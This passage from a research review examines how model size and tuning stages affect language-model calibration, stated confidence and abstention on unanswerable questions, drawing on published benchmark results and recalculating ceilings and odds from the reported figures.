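A more direct test compares base and tuned versions at each size. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (Hu, Minixhofer and Collier, 2025) does this for Google's Gemma-3 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question. The paper mainly studies a repair that blends the weights of the two versions, but its measurements of the unblended models are useful for comparing sizes.

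The first three columns of figures in the table are theirs. The last two are a calculation from those published figures.

| Model | Base ECE | Tuned ECE | Tuned accuracy | ECE if always certain | Tuned ECE as a share of that ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 1B | 0.07 | 0.66 | 14.2% | 0.86 | 77% |
| Gemma-3 4B | 0.02 | 0.64 | 29.8% | 0.70 | 91% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 0.02 | 0.53 | 39.8% | 0.60 | 88% |
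| Gemma-3 27B | 0.04 | 0.48 | 47.8% | 0.52 | 92% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.06 | 0.33 | 28.1% | 0.72 | 46% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.04 | 0.47 | 32.8% | 0.67 | 70% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.06 | 0.45 | 43.1% | 0.57 | 79% |

The base models have low ECE at every size, so scale has little room to improve them. Tuning raises ECE several times over in every row. Among the tuned Gemma-3 models, ECE falls with size, from 0.66 to 0.48, but that column alone is not enough to show that scale restores calibration.

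This conclusion is wrong because the ECE ceiling falls as models become more accurate, even if none of them becomes less certain. A model that gives 100% confidence to every answer has an ECE of one minus its accuracy, so its ECE is 0.858 if it gets 14.2% of questions right and 0.522 if it gets 47.8% right.

The tuned Gemma-3 models do not improve with size relative to that ceiling. The 4-billion-parameter model is at 91% of the ceiling and the 27-billion-parameter model is at 92%. Qwen2.5 gets worse with size, going from 46% to 79%, and its largest model also has a higher ECE than its smallest.

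The same figures give a rough estimate of average confidence. If a model is overconfident in every bin, its ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy, so adding ECE and accuracy gives its average confidence. From the smallest model to the largest, this is about 80%, 94%, 93% and 96% for Gemma-3, and 61%, 80% and 88% for Qwen2.5. The largest tuned model is the most confident in both families, and in Gemma-3 accuracy rises faster than confidence because confidence is already close to 100%.

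Results on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, support this reading. Tuned Gemma-3's accuracy rises only from 29% at 4 billion parameters to 36% at 27 billion. If larger models were better at doubting their wrong answers, their ECE could still fall substantially, but it drops only from 0.637 to 0.590. As a share of the ceiling, it rises from 90% to 93%. Hu and colleagues also measured average confidence on GPQA directly and found that tuning raised it from around 40% to over 90%, which agrees with the estimate from adding ECE and accuracy.

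On BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, Gemma-3's ECE falls by more than a third between 4 and 27 billion parameters, while accuracy rises from 50% to 67%. ECE as a share of its ceiling falls only from 95% to 92%. Qwen2.5 is less consistent across benchmarks. Between 3 and 7 billion parameters, its share rises from 49% to 69% on GPQA but falls from 85% to 83% on BBH.

### A check on the ceiling calculation

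The share of the maximum is also a biased measure of overconfidence, because it can rise with accuracy even when the push from the reward is the same. In the earlier table of calibrated models, which all received the same push, overconfidence was 79% of its maximum for the model with 60% accuracy, 83% at 75% accuracy and 85% at 90%. A small increase in the share is therefore weak evidence that tuning distorts larger models more.

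Using odds avoids this problem in the simple formula. The odds of an answer being right are the probability that it is right divided by the probability that it is wrong. Dividing the odds implied by average confidence by the odds implied by accuracy gives the factor by which the model overstates its odds of being right. For Gemma-3 27B, 95.6% confidence means odds of about 21.7 and 47.8% accuracy means odds of about 0.92, so the model overstates its odds by a factor of about 24.

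From the smallest Gemma-3 model to the largest, the factors are about 25, 37, 20 and 24, with no clear trend. For Qwen2.5, they are about 4, 8 and 10, so the increase in that family is probably more than a side effect of accuracy. These numbers are crude because they treat average confidence as if it applied to every question, and they come from a handful of models. Still, neither calculation shows tuned models regaining their uncertainty with size.

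ECE differs much more between Llama-3.1-8B and the Gemma-3 models than between sizes of Gemma-3. The tuned Llama-3.1-8B has an ECE of 0.191 on MMLU-Pro, which is only 31% of the ceiling at its accuracy of 37.7%. It overstates its odds of being correct by a factor of about 2. Gemma-3 12B is larger and has similar accuracy, but its ECE is nearly three times as high.

### Stated confidence barely moves

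These results concern token confidence, but a model with overconfident token probabilities could in principle still state sensible confidence figures when asked. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (Shen, 2026) tested this in eleven tuned models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma-3 families, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The models were asked to give an answer letter and a whole-number confidence for questions from ARC-Challenge, which covers school science, and TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions.

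Shen shuffled the answer options in TruthfulQA before running any model. In the version Shen started with, the right answer was the first option in all 817 questions, so a model that always chose A would have scored 100%. Small models often favour particular positions, so the original order could have made them look much more accurate than they were.

The table gives the smallest and largest model of each family.

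| Model | ARC accuracy | ARC ECE | ARC AUROC | TruthfulQA accuracy | TruthfulQA ECE | TruthfulQA AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 33.7% | 0.497 | 0.522 | 22.4% | 0.631 | 0.477 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 91.8% | 0.023 | 0.655 | 78.5% | 0.129 | 0.629 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 26.4% | 0.546 | 0.531 | 24.8% | 0.539 | 0.503 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.8% | 0.164 | 0.538 | 50.7% | 0.401 | 0.519 |
| Gemma-3 1B | 25.5% | 0.687 | 0.516 | 23.7% | 0.675 | 0.489 |
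| Gemma-3 12B | 89.2% | 0.068 | 0.509 | 67.1% | 0.262 | 0.640 |

Shen concludes that calibration, as measured by ECE, improved with scale because accuracy rose towards a fixed level of confidence. Qwen2.5 14B has an ECE of 0.023 on ARC, as low as a typical base model's, but the median stated confidence was between 0.80 and 1.00 for every model on both sets of questions. The smallest Qwen2.5 model was right a third of the time and stated roughly the same confidence as the largest, which was right nine times in ten.

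The same model can look well calibrated on one test and poorly calibrated on another. Qwen2.5 14B's ECE is more than five times as high on TruthfulQA as on ARC, because it gets more answers wrong on TruthfulQA and its stated confidence doesn't fall enough to match. Its low ECE on ARC may be due in large part to the difficulty of the questions, which happens to put its accuracy close to the 90% confidence it usually states.

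One exception to the ECE trend also fits the explanation. Between 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 gains more than eight points of accuracy on ARC, but its ECE rises slightly, from 0.210 to 0.229. Higher accuracy would have lowered the ECE if confidence had stayed the same, so the larger model's stated confidence must have been higher.

### Better at answering or better at doubting?

AUROC is a better measure of uncertainty because it does not automatically improve with accuracy. Shen's AUROC results are mixed. Qwen2.5 improves with size on both tests, from close to chance to about 0.63 and 0.66. Gemma-3 improves on TruthfulQA but stays at chance on ARC, where its largest model answers 89.2% of questions correctly but its confidence does not distinguish those answers from its mistakes. Llama hardly changes on either test.

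Larger models were more accurate and sometimes also better at discriminating between right and wrong answers, but the gains in discrimination were small. Even with the best AUROC, 0.655, a model ranks a right answer above a wrong one only about two times in three. The largest Qwen2.5 model made only about 104 mistakes on ARC, so its AUROC is uncertain by several hundredths.

The practical effect is clearest when a system uses confidence to decide which questions to pass to a person. Shen used 200 graded questions per test to look for a confidence threshold that would keep errors among the answers not passed on below 20%, with a statistical guarantee. Shen found one for only three of the 22 combinations of model and test, all involving the 7- or 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model.

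On ARC, the 14-billion-parameter model kept 99.8% of the questions and got 8.1% of those wrong. Its error rate on all the questions was 8.2%, so it qualified almost entirely because it was accurate, and filtering by confidence made almost no difference. On TruthfulQA, the threshold kept 43.6% of the questions and cut the error rate from 21.5% to 14.2%. The model's stated confidence was useful there, but the system had to set aside more than half the questions.

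Other measures of uncertainty have no simple relation to size either. Matta and colleagues ran smaller tests on nine models and found that size did not track most of their measures of whether confidences were logically consistent. Among Llama models from 8 to 405 billion parameters, abstention stayed about the same.

### Comparing models at the same accuracy

Another way to separate the two effects is to hold accuracy fixed. Hager, Zeng and Andrews (2026), in *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models*, did this with Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3 12B and Phi-4 (14B). They kept only the MMLU-Pro questions that all three models answered correctly (780) or all three got wrong (656), so each model's accuracy was 54.3%.

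Before this filtering, larger models looked better. The Brier score for confidence measured after the answer was 0.423 for Llama, 0.387 for Gemma and 0.265 for Phi-4. But accuracy also rose with size, from 37% to 53% to 68%. On the filtered questions, the Brier score instead got worse with each step up in size.

This is suggestive, but three data points from three developers can't establish a trend. The selection also favours questions that are either easy enough for all the models or too hard for any of them. A larger model might do better on the questions in between, where doubt is most useful.

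A more serious problem is that the scores may not reflect the models' own confidence. They came from probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations and estimate whether its answer is right. Hager and colleagues trained the probes on easy questions to test what happens when hard ones are unavailable for training. A stronger model makes fewer mistakes on easy questions, so its probe has fewer examples of failure to learn from.

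Other experiments by Hager and colleagues suggest that the number of mistakes in the training data matters a great deal. For the Llama model, they compared probes trained on questions it answered with 90% accuracy and with 100% accuracy. Moving to 100% worsened the Brier score from 0.464 to 0.622 on MMLU-Pro and from 0.542 to 0.743 on GPQA. They also trained probes while deliberately degrading the models, which produced more mistakes. Those probes showed no consistent decline with model size on the matched questions. The original decline may therefore reflect a shortage of mistakes in the training data more than a loss of uncertainty in larger models.

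The comparison's method is still valuable because it shows that the ranking of three models can reverse once accuracy is equal. This is a reason to be cautious about treating an ordinary Brier score as a measure of how well a model's confidence reflects what it can and cannot answer correctly.

### Evidence that larger models keep more uncertainty

The best case for scale comes from *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (Sui, 2026), in which language models were given the beginnings of published short stories and wrote the next sentence. Each model scored its own sentence and the real author's by surprisal, the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave each token. The ratio of the author's surprisal to the model's measures how much more predictable the model's sentence is under the model's own probabilities.

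Base models had a ratio of about 2.1 to 2.3 at every size. Tuning usually increased the ratio, but by less in larger models. The table gives the results for stories from *The New Yorker*. The last column shows how much the surprisal of the model's own sentences fell, and both percentage columns are calculated from Sui's figures.

| Model | Ratio before tuning | Ratio after tuning | Increase in ratio | Fall in the model's own surprisal |
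|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 7B | 2.18 | 3.01 | 38% | 18% |
| OLMo-2 13B | 2.19 | 2.48 | 13% | 8% |
| OLMo-2 32B | 2.15 | 2.32 | 8% | 7% |
| OLMo-3 7B | 2.20 | 3.30 | 50% | 22% |
| OLMo-3 32B | 2.15 | 2.99 | 39% | 19% |
| Gemma-3 4B | 2.21 | 3.90 | 76% | 33% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 2.15 | 3.29 | 53% | 27% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 2.33 | 3.60 | 55% | 25% |

In OLMo-2, the increase shrinks from 38% at 7 billion parameters to 8% at 32 billion. The increase is also smaller in the largest OLMo-3 and Gemma-3 models than in the smallest, although Gemma-3 does not improve between 12 and 27 billion. A second collection of stories, by workshop writers, shows the same overall trend in all three families.

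The ratio exaggerates the gap between authors and models because each model scores its own writing, and a model assigns lower surprisal to text sampled from its own distribution than to someone else's. Sui tested this by having Llama-3.1-8B score the sentences of four other tuned models. The ratios fell from between 2 and 4 to between 1.02 and 1.16. The size effect in Gemma-3 also disappeared, with the 4- and 12-billion-parameter models receiving identical surprisal scores on the *New Yorker* stories. The test did not include OLMo-2, which had the strongest size effect.

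However, self-scoring is less of a problem for the last column, which measures how spread out a model's own distribution is. The average surprisal of a model's own unrestricted samples is a standard estimate of that spread. By this measure, too, tuning sharpened the larger models' distributions less in all three families. This is good evidence that some aspects of the loss of uncertainty can be milder in larger models.

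Another measure complicates the result: how strongly a continuation depends on the preceding story. Sui gives this measure more weight because it is less sensitive to who does the scoring. The extra dependence that tuning introduces shrinks with size in both OLMo families. The trend is reversed in Gemma-3 on *New Yorker* stories, where tuning slightly reduces the dependence at 4 billion parameters but increases it at 27 billion.

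Measures of variety in stories also cannot show whether a model is calibrated, or whether it is less confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones, because a story has no correct next sentence. Gemma-3's larger tuned models lose a smaller share of their variety in stories than the smaller ones do. But on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, the 27-billion-parameter model is just as close to complete certainty as the 4-billion-parameter model, and both put nearly all their probability on one letter.

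### What released families cannot show

Models in the same family differ in more than parameter count. Developers may use different tuning data, a different reward model or more training steps at different sizes. They may also train smaller models on a larger one's outputs, a procedure called distillation. Sui suggests that distillation could explain why Gemma-3 writes so predictably. If the use of distillation varies within a family, it may partly explain a trend across sizes.

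Shen's Llama comparison has a similar problem, because the two smaller models come from the Llama 3.2 release and the largest from Llama 3.1. The smallest model also failed to give a usable confidence in more than a quarter of its responses, and its ECE excludes those responses. The comparison therefore leaves out a larger share of answers from the smallest model than from the largest.

Differences between training recipes can have as large an effect as model size. In Sui's study, Llama-3.1-8B and the 24-billion-parameter Mistral-Small did not lose surprisal after tuning, while every size of Gemma-3 lost at least a quarter. Llama-3.1-8B was also the least overconfident tuned model, relative to its ceiling, in the comparison by Hu and colleagues. The agreement between two such different tests suggests that something in how Meta trained this fairly small model preserved more of its uncertainty,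 but neither study can show what it was.

The model sizes are also limited, with the largest tuned models here having 27 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions, 14 billion in Shen's tests and 32 billion in the story study. Much larger models could behave differently, but this is increasingly hard to measure on standard benchmarks, where high accuracy leaves little room for overconfidence. Testing calibration requires questions that the model still gets wrong, which are expensive to find. Hager and colleagues note that GPQA cost about $120,000 to build, and that the best models' scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert questions designed to stay difficult, rose from below 10% to over 60% within a year.

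A cleaner experiment would start with base models like Pythia, which differ in size but share their pretraining data. Researchers would tune each model on the same examples with the same reward model and KL penalty, then compare it with its own base version. They would also report AUROC and compare calibration at similar accuracy, using questions that even the largest model often gets wrong. None of the size comparisons reviewed here did all of this. Using one reward model for every size would isolate the effect of the assistant's size, but it would be less like how developers scale, since they often enlarge the reward model along with the assistant.

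## Comparisons across training stages: does more of the usual tuning help?

Some developers publish a checkpoint of a model after each stage of its training. These checkpoints share an architecture, a size and pretraining data, so differences between them come from tuning. The effect of tuning is much harder to isolate when comparing models of different sizes. The checkpoints can also show whether later tuning repairs the overconfidence that earlier tuning introduced. According to the formula for preference tuning, repeated rounds on the same reward will make overconfidence worse. But later stages usually use new data and a new reward, so their effect has to be measured.

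### Token confidence from stage to stage

He, Cui and colleagues (2023) made one of the first such comparisons in *Investigating Uncertainty Calibration of Aligned Language Models Under the Multiple-Choice Setting*. They tested 7-billion-parameter Llama models on MMLU after pretraining, after SFT and, for one of the two lineages, after preference tuning. Average confidence rose at every stage, whether or not accuracy did. They also compared finished chat models of 7 to 70 billion parameters with their base versions. Across seven tasks, every chat model had a higher average ECE than its base model.

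How well calibrated the base models looked depended on the prompt. The probability of an answer letter combines the chance that the model starts its reply with a letter at all and the chance that it picks this letter if it does:

$$P(\text{"B"}) = P(\text{starts with a letter}) \times P(\text{B, given that it starts with a letter}).$$

If a base model starts its answer with a letter 30% of the time and chooses B in 80% of those cases, its measured confidence in B is 24%. If the prompt includes solved examples that show the expected format, the model will almost always start with a letter, and its measured confidence rises to about 80% even though it has learned nothing about the question. He and colleagues found roughly this pattern in base models, which were underconfident without examples and well calibrated with five. In chat models, the examples had little effect on overconfidence.

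He and colleagues then asked whether tuning could teach the format without changing the model's confidence in its answers. They wrote the options as "(A)" and "(B)" and tuned a 13-billion-parameter Llama model to judge whether pairs of questions were duplicates. One version was trained to predict only the opening bracket, another only the letter, and a third both. On MMLU, the bracket-only version was about as accurate and as well calibrated as the base model with examples, while the other two were overconfident.

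All three versions used supervised tuning with the same loss, so the damage depended on which tokens they learned to predict. This is evidence about the cause, but it doesn't provide a general remedy. Open-ended answers have no single token that marks the format, so developers can't easily separate format from content.

Tuning can improve calibration by one measure and worsen it by another. *Does Alignment Tuning Really Break LLMs' Internal Confidence?* (Oh and Hwang, 2024) compared base and tuned versions of seven open models on multiple-choice tasks. Tuning lowered ECE in a few cases, such as Llama-3-8B on the humanities questions in MMLU. In the same cases, static calibration error, which also includes the probabilities of the options the model did not choose, rose or hardly changed.

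The results also depended on how Oh and Hwang measured confidence. When they scored each option by the least probable token in its text, static calibration error fell by 1% to 6% for Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B on two tasks. When they used the answer letters instead, the error rose for every model on every task. They consider the letter-based measure the stricter test because options such as "2.2 × 10¹¹ kg" and "2.2 × 10¹⁴ kg" share most of their text, whereas the letters share none.

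Ranking the models from most to least harmed also gave nearly the same order on every task. OLMo-7B always had the largest relative increase in error and Qwen2-72B the smallest. Oh and Hwang attribute this to differences in tuning data and methods. That is plausible, but the two largest models were usually among the least affected, so size or accuracy may also play a part.

### When every sample gives the same answer

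Semantic confidence works only if a model's samples sometimes disagree. In the earlier example, tuning turned a 60/40 split between two answers into 92/8. Ten samples from the original model would all agree about 0.6% of the time, compared with about 43% after tuning. With a 99/1 split, all ten would agree about 90% of the time.

In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) measured how often this happens at different stages of training. Liu sampled ten answers to each of 200 TruthfulQA questions, stopping each answer at 40 tokens, and counted two answers as the same if they shared enough pairs of adjacent characters or were linked by a chain of such matches. The table includes Zephyr, a chat model built on Mistral-7B, and Tulu 3, the Allen Institute for AI's open series of models built on Meta's Llama 3.1.

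| Starting model | Stage | Questions where all ten answers form one group | Average number of groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Base | 0.0% | 9.28 |
| | SFT | 1.5% | 8.63 |
| | SFT and DPO (Zephyr) | 4.0% | 8.01 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Base | 0.0% | 9.46 |
| | SFT | 0.0% | 9.02 |
| | SFT, DPO and RLVR (Tulu 3) | 0.5% | 9.31 |
| Qwen3-14B | Base | 1.0% | 9.26 |
| | Fully tuned | 28.5% | 3.58 |

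Liu concludes that DPO is the main cause of the collapse into a single answer, but the evidence is thin. In the Zephyr chain, the increase from 1.5% to 4.0% is from three questions to eight, which could easily be chance. The average number of groups fell by about as much during SFT as during DPO. Qwen3-14B has by far the largest collapse, but its developer has not released a version from between the two stages, so nobody can tell which one caused the loss.

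The Tulu 3 chain is more encouraging. SFT reduced the average number of groups from 9.46 to 9.02, and the later stages raised it to 9.31. Liu found no statistically significant difference between that figure and the base model's. Further tuning can therefore restore some variety, but SFT had removed very little in this chain, and the published figures do not separate the effect of DPO from that of RLVR.

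### What token entropy retains

Among questions where all ten samples agree, semantic confidence is always 100%, so its AUROC is 0.5. Tuned Qwen3-14B's samples all agreed on 40% of the full set of 790 TruthfulQA questions. On those questions, Liu found that token entropy still had an AUROC of 0.603.

Token entropy measures how spread out the model's next-token probabilities are, averaged over the answer. It can retain information that ten samples miss. A model that gives an answer 97% of the time will produce it in all ten samples about three times in four, and a model that gives it 99.9% of the time will almost always do so. Ten matching samples look the same in both cases, but the token probabilities differ. In the Zephyr chain, average token entropy fell from 1.175 in the base model to 1.055 after SFT and 0.776 after DPO, which is about two thirds of the base model's value.

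The remaining signal is weak, however, with an AUROC only about 0.1 above chance. Token entropy also rises when a model spreads probability across several wordings of the same answer. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model graded the answers for correctness, and its grades matched labels based on TruthfulQA's reference answers only 77% of the time.

On school maths problems, token entropy reached 0.724, but answer length alone reached 0.849. Adding entropy to length improved the prediction by only 0.002. Longer answers were more often wrong, probably because harder problems take more steps.

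These results seem to conflict with those of Matta and colleagues, who found that agreement among samples was by far the best signal for a Qwen reasoning model. The questions probably explain much of the difference. A model that has learned one of the misconceptions in TruthfulQA is likely to repeat it in every sample. Matta and colleagues used obscure factual questions, on which a model that hasn't learned the answer tends to give a different one each time.

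### How far to trust the figures on agreement

The share of questions with a single answer depends heavily on how the samples are grouped. On the same 200 questions, grouping by character overlap gave 28.5% for tuned Qwen3-14B, while using models that judge whether two answers imply each other gave 6% to 9%. On the full set of questions, an embedding model, which compares numerical representations of meaning, gave 79% instead of 40%.

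The ranking of models is also uncertain. Mistral-7B-Instruct had a collapse rate of only 1.0% when measured by character overlap, the same as the Qwen3 base model. On 50 questions, its rate was 78% with one embedding model and 92% with another. The two embedding models barely agreed on which questions produced more groups of answers (correlation 0.033). Liu treats the two high rates as independent confirmation of the collapse, but if both embedding models were grouping answers by meaning, they should have agreed much more often about individual questions.

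Answer length has a large effect too. On 50 questions, raising the limit from 40 to 200 tokens lowered the rate for Qwen3-14B from 32% to 8%. Some of this fall is mechanical, since longer texts with the same meaning have more room to differ in wording. Liu's main text also wrongly reports that the rate rises as the overlap threshold becomes stricter, which is impossible because a stricter threshold can only split groups. The appendix reports that the rate falls.

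The comparison between the two versions of Qwen3-14B is still informative, because both went through the same procedure and the average number of groups fell from 9.26 to 3.58. However, Liu compared training stages only by character overlap, which can count a change of wording as a change of answer. Assistants tend to phrase their answers more uniformly than base models do, so part of the fall probably reflects style. The results also come from a single author's pipeline, and the figures for individual stages need to be replicated with a better measure of meaning.

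### Better calibration with worse ranking

Further tuning can improve calibration and still make confidence less useful for telling correct answers from incorrect ones. Matta and colleagues compared Llama-3.1-70B with Nemotron, a version Nvidia trained with RLHF, and measured confidence by agreement among samples. Calibration error, measured with a variant of ECE that gives more weight to large gaps between confidence and accuracy, fell from 0.365 to 0.325. But AUROC fell from 0.591 to 0.498, which is no better than chance.

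After RLHF, Nemotron's confidence no longer helped to identify its mistakes, although its lower calibration error alone would suggest that RLHF had restored some of the model's uncertainty. The original model's confidence was only a little better than chance at identifying mistakes, so the loss was small.

This single comparison used only 200 questions, so each AUROC is uncertain by about 0.04 or more, and the fall could be partly noise. The comparison isolates the effect of RLHF only if the starting model was Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, the version Nvidia trained further. If it started from the base model instead, the difference also includes the effect of Meta's own tuning.

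### Abstention through the stages of Tulu 3

A user may care more about whether a model admits that it can't answer than about its hidden probabilities. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested this for 20 models on 20 datasets with over 35,000 unanswerable questions. These questions have no known answer, rest on a false premise, concern events after the model's training, depend on personal opinion, or leave out essential information. For example, a user might ask how much of a drug to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram without stating the dog's weight.

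The main measure is recall, the share of these questions on which the model abstained. Asking for clarification, pointing out a false premise or adding a clear caveat all counted as abstention. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters judged the responses and matched human labels 88% of the time. The judge's prompt also included a label showing whether abstention was appropriate, which may have influenced its decisions. Most models rarely abstained on questions that did have an answer, so high recall generally did not come from abstaining on everything.

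The table gives average recall, and average accuracy on answerable questions, for models built on Llama 3.1. Meta's own Instruct models are in the last row.

| Stage | Recall, 8B | Recall, 70B | Accuracy, 8B | Accuracy, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 44% | 49% | 42% | 50% |
| Tulu 3 after SFT | 43% | 57% | 65% | 70% |
| Tulu 3 after DPO | 53% | 67% | 74% | 79% |
| Tulu 3 after RLVR | 51% | 66% | 75% | 79% |
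| Llama 3.1 Instruct | 66% | 64% | 70% | 74% |

DPO raised recall by ten points at both model sizes, making the models more likely to respond that a question had no good answer. This type of training also often makes token probabilities overconfident. The two results are compatible because people may prefer a response that points out a flaw in the question, and preference tuning can train a model to give such responses without making its probabilities more accurate. RLVR then reduced recall by two points in the smaller model and one in the larger.

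The gains varied by type of question. On questions with missing context, tuning lowered the 8-billion-parameter Tulu model's recall below that of its base model, and most of the drop came during SFT. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that the tuning data contained few such questions. The data did include the training portion of CoCoNot, one of the collections in the benchmark, so Tulu was trained on some of the types of question it was later tested on. Both points suggest that the model learned to recognize particular kinds of unanswerable question more than to respond to uncertainty in general.

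Kirichenko and colleagues conclude that model size has almost no effect on abstention. This is true of Meta's Instruct models, where recall was 66% at 8 billion parameters and still only 68% at 405 billion. But in Tulu 3, the larger model was 14 or 15 points ahead of the smaller one after every stage of tuning. Since an Instruct model with 8 billion parameters reached 66%, Tulu's gap is more likely due to how well its recipe worked at the smaller size than to a general limit on small models.

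### The cost of reasoning training

The largest losses came from training models to write out long chains of reasoning. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the instruction-tuned models they were built from. Recall fell from 66% in Llama 3.3 70B to 46% in DeepSeek R1 Distill, and from 71% in Qwen2.5 32B to 43% in s1.1. The average fall, which the paper gives as 24%, is therefore 24 percentage points. Accuracy on answerable questions rose by three points for one model and five for the other.

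Both of these models were tuned to imitate reasoning written by a stronger model, which is a form of SFT, and neither was trained by reinforcement learning. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that rewarding only correct answers favours definite ones. Such rewards could have affected these two models only indirectly, if the stronger model passed on habits from its own reinforcement learning. The benchmark isolates RLVR only in the final stage of Tulu 3, where the score fell by one or two points.

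The reasoning often contained doubts that did not appear in the answer. On one multiple-choice question, s1.1 had to find how fast the top of a ladder was sliding down a wall without being given the ladder's length. In its reasoning, it noted several times that the length was missing and tried various lengths to see which would fit one of the options, then ended with a definite choice. Longer reasoning generally raised s1.1's accuracy, but its abstention stayed flat or fell. For OpenAI's o1, changing the amount of reasoning had no consistent effect.

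Part of the fall may come from the test. To end the reasoning, Kirichenko and colleagues inserted the words "Final Answer", which could itself encourage a definite reply. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, avoided this problem by telling models to reply "I don't know" if a problem lacked information. Even so, the models often failed to abstain on competition maths problems that had been made unanswerable:

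| Model | Abstained on unanswerable problems |
|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 16.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 21.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 37.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 54.2% |

The larger model did better in both Qwen groups. But results differed more between families than between sizes, since Qwen3-8B abstained more often than the 14-billion-parameter R1 model. All five are small open models, well behind current systems, so the percentages may not apply to newer assistants.

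When the models failed, they either invented the missing information or kept reasoning in circles until they ran out of tokens. Liu and colleagues interrupted these attempts and asked for an immediate answer. In more than half of the cases where a model was going in circles, it could correctly abstain at one of these interruptions. Probes of the models' activations also distinguished answerable from unanswerable problems, in most cases with over 80% accuracy by the end of the reasoning. After reasoning training, these models therefore had a usable signal of whether a problem was answerable, but they often did not act on it.

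### Stage, recipe and amount

The name of a training stage does not predict its effect very well. DPO raised abstention in Tulu 3, but in an earlier comparison of Mistral-7B checkpoints it was the step that damaged calibration. SFT was harmful when He and colleagues applied it to the answer letter, but not when they applied it to an opening bracket. The most consistent effect is that token confidence tends to rise as tuning proceeds, but the evidence for this comes mainly from older models answering multiple-choice questions.

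The training recipe (the data, reward and settings) explains more. Meta's Instruct model and Tulu 3 both started from Llama-3.1-8B, but their recall on unanswerable questions differed by 15 points, more than any single stage of Tulu 3 contributed. Zephyr and Tulu 3 both used DPO with a KL coefficient of $\beta = 0.1$, yet only Zephyr continued to lose variety after SFT. Their different base models confound this comparison, but $\beta$ alone cannot account for the difference.

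The effect of the amount of tuning is the least certain. Meta put its Instruct models through several rounds of SFT and DPO, while Tulu 3 had one of each followed by RLVR. If more rounds always reduced abstention, the Instruct models should have done worse than Tulu 3. At 8 billion parameters they did much better, though at 70 billion they were two points behind. But the data also differed, so this does not show that extra rounds help. None of these studies isolated the effect of amount by varying the length of a tuning run while keeping the data and reward fixed.

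Another round of the same tuning is therefore unlikely to help a developer whose assistant is overconfident. The clearest improvement was in Tulu 3's abstention, where the new round used a different objective and the training data included examples of the desired behavior. Even there, the model remained poor at noticing missing context, which was apparently neglected in its training data.

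## Observation of released models: how well current systems know when they are wrong

The training-stage comparisons used open models, most of them much weaker than the strongest systems of late 2026, which include Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6 series and Google's Gemini 4. Outsiders can only query the strongest systems, so the evidence is limited to their answers, their stated confidence and when they decline to answer.

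Developers' reports give only partial evidence. The Next Web (2026) reports that in OpenAI's tests, the hallucination rate (how often a model presents something false as fact) fell from 12.2% to 4.2% with GPT-6 Astra. The drop alone doesn't show whether the model knew more or guessed less often.

Claude Mythos 5.1 was more willing to guess than Mythos 5 on factual questions answered from memory. Anthropic reports that it abstained less often, gave more right and more wrong answers, and had a slightly lower net score. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) says that Mythos is the same underlying model as Fable but without some of its safeguards.

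### Stated confidence on very hard questions

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 expert-written questions from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI. Each model gives an answer and states its confidence. The calibration error resembles ECE, but it squares each gap before averaging and then takes the square root, so large gaps count for more. As with ECE, a model that is always certain scores about 100 minus its accuracy.

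The accuracy and error figures below come from Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard of August 2025 and its 2026 successor, Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*. The encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* matches several of the 2026 scores to models. The last two columns are calculated from the scores.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Error if always certain | Share of that error |
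|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.6% | 72 | 78 | 92% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.4% | 51 | 54 | 95% |
| GPT-5 Pro | 31.6% | 49 | 68 | 72% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3% | 38 | 56 | 68% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.4% | 46 | 66 | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2% | 47 | 64 | 74% |

Gemini's error fell by 21 points between the two versions, but its accuracy rose by 25, so its confidence was about as close to total as before. GPT's error also fell mostly because its accuracy rose. The controlled size comparisons showed the same pattern in much weaker models.

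A model can be as accurate as Gemini 3.1 Pro and much less overconfident. The second-ranked entry in 2026 has almost the same accuracy, 46.5%, but an error of 20 instead of 51. Similarly, in August 2025 one entry had 20.3% accuracy and an error of 34, while Gemini 2.5 Pro had 21.6% and 72. *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?* (Han, Lee and colleagues, 2025) had already reported that those two models had much lower errors than their predecessors. The best-calibrated models have improved since August 2025, but the most accurate model is not clearly better calibrated. GPT-5 led in August 2025 with 25.3% accuracy and an error of 50, which is 67% of the error it would have had if it were always certain. The 2026 leader has 54.8% accuracy and a lower error, 39, but that is 86% of the error it would have if it were always certain.

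The test probably exaggerates overconfidence, especially in older models. Scale accepted questions for review only if several leading models of the time failed them, or did no better than chance on the multiple-choice ones. Even a well-calibrated model looks overconfident on questions chosen because it got them wrong. Scale did not use newer models to select the questions, and this difference may explain some of the apparent progress since the first results, when errors were above 80.

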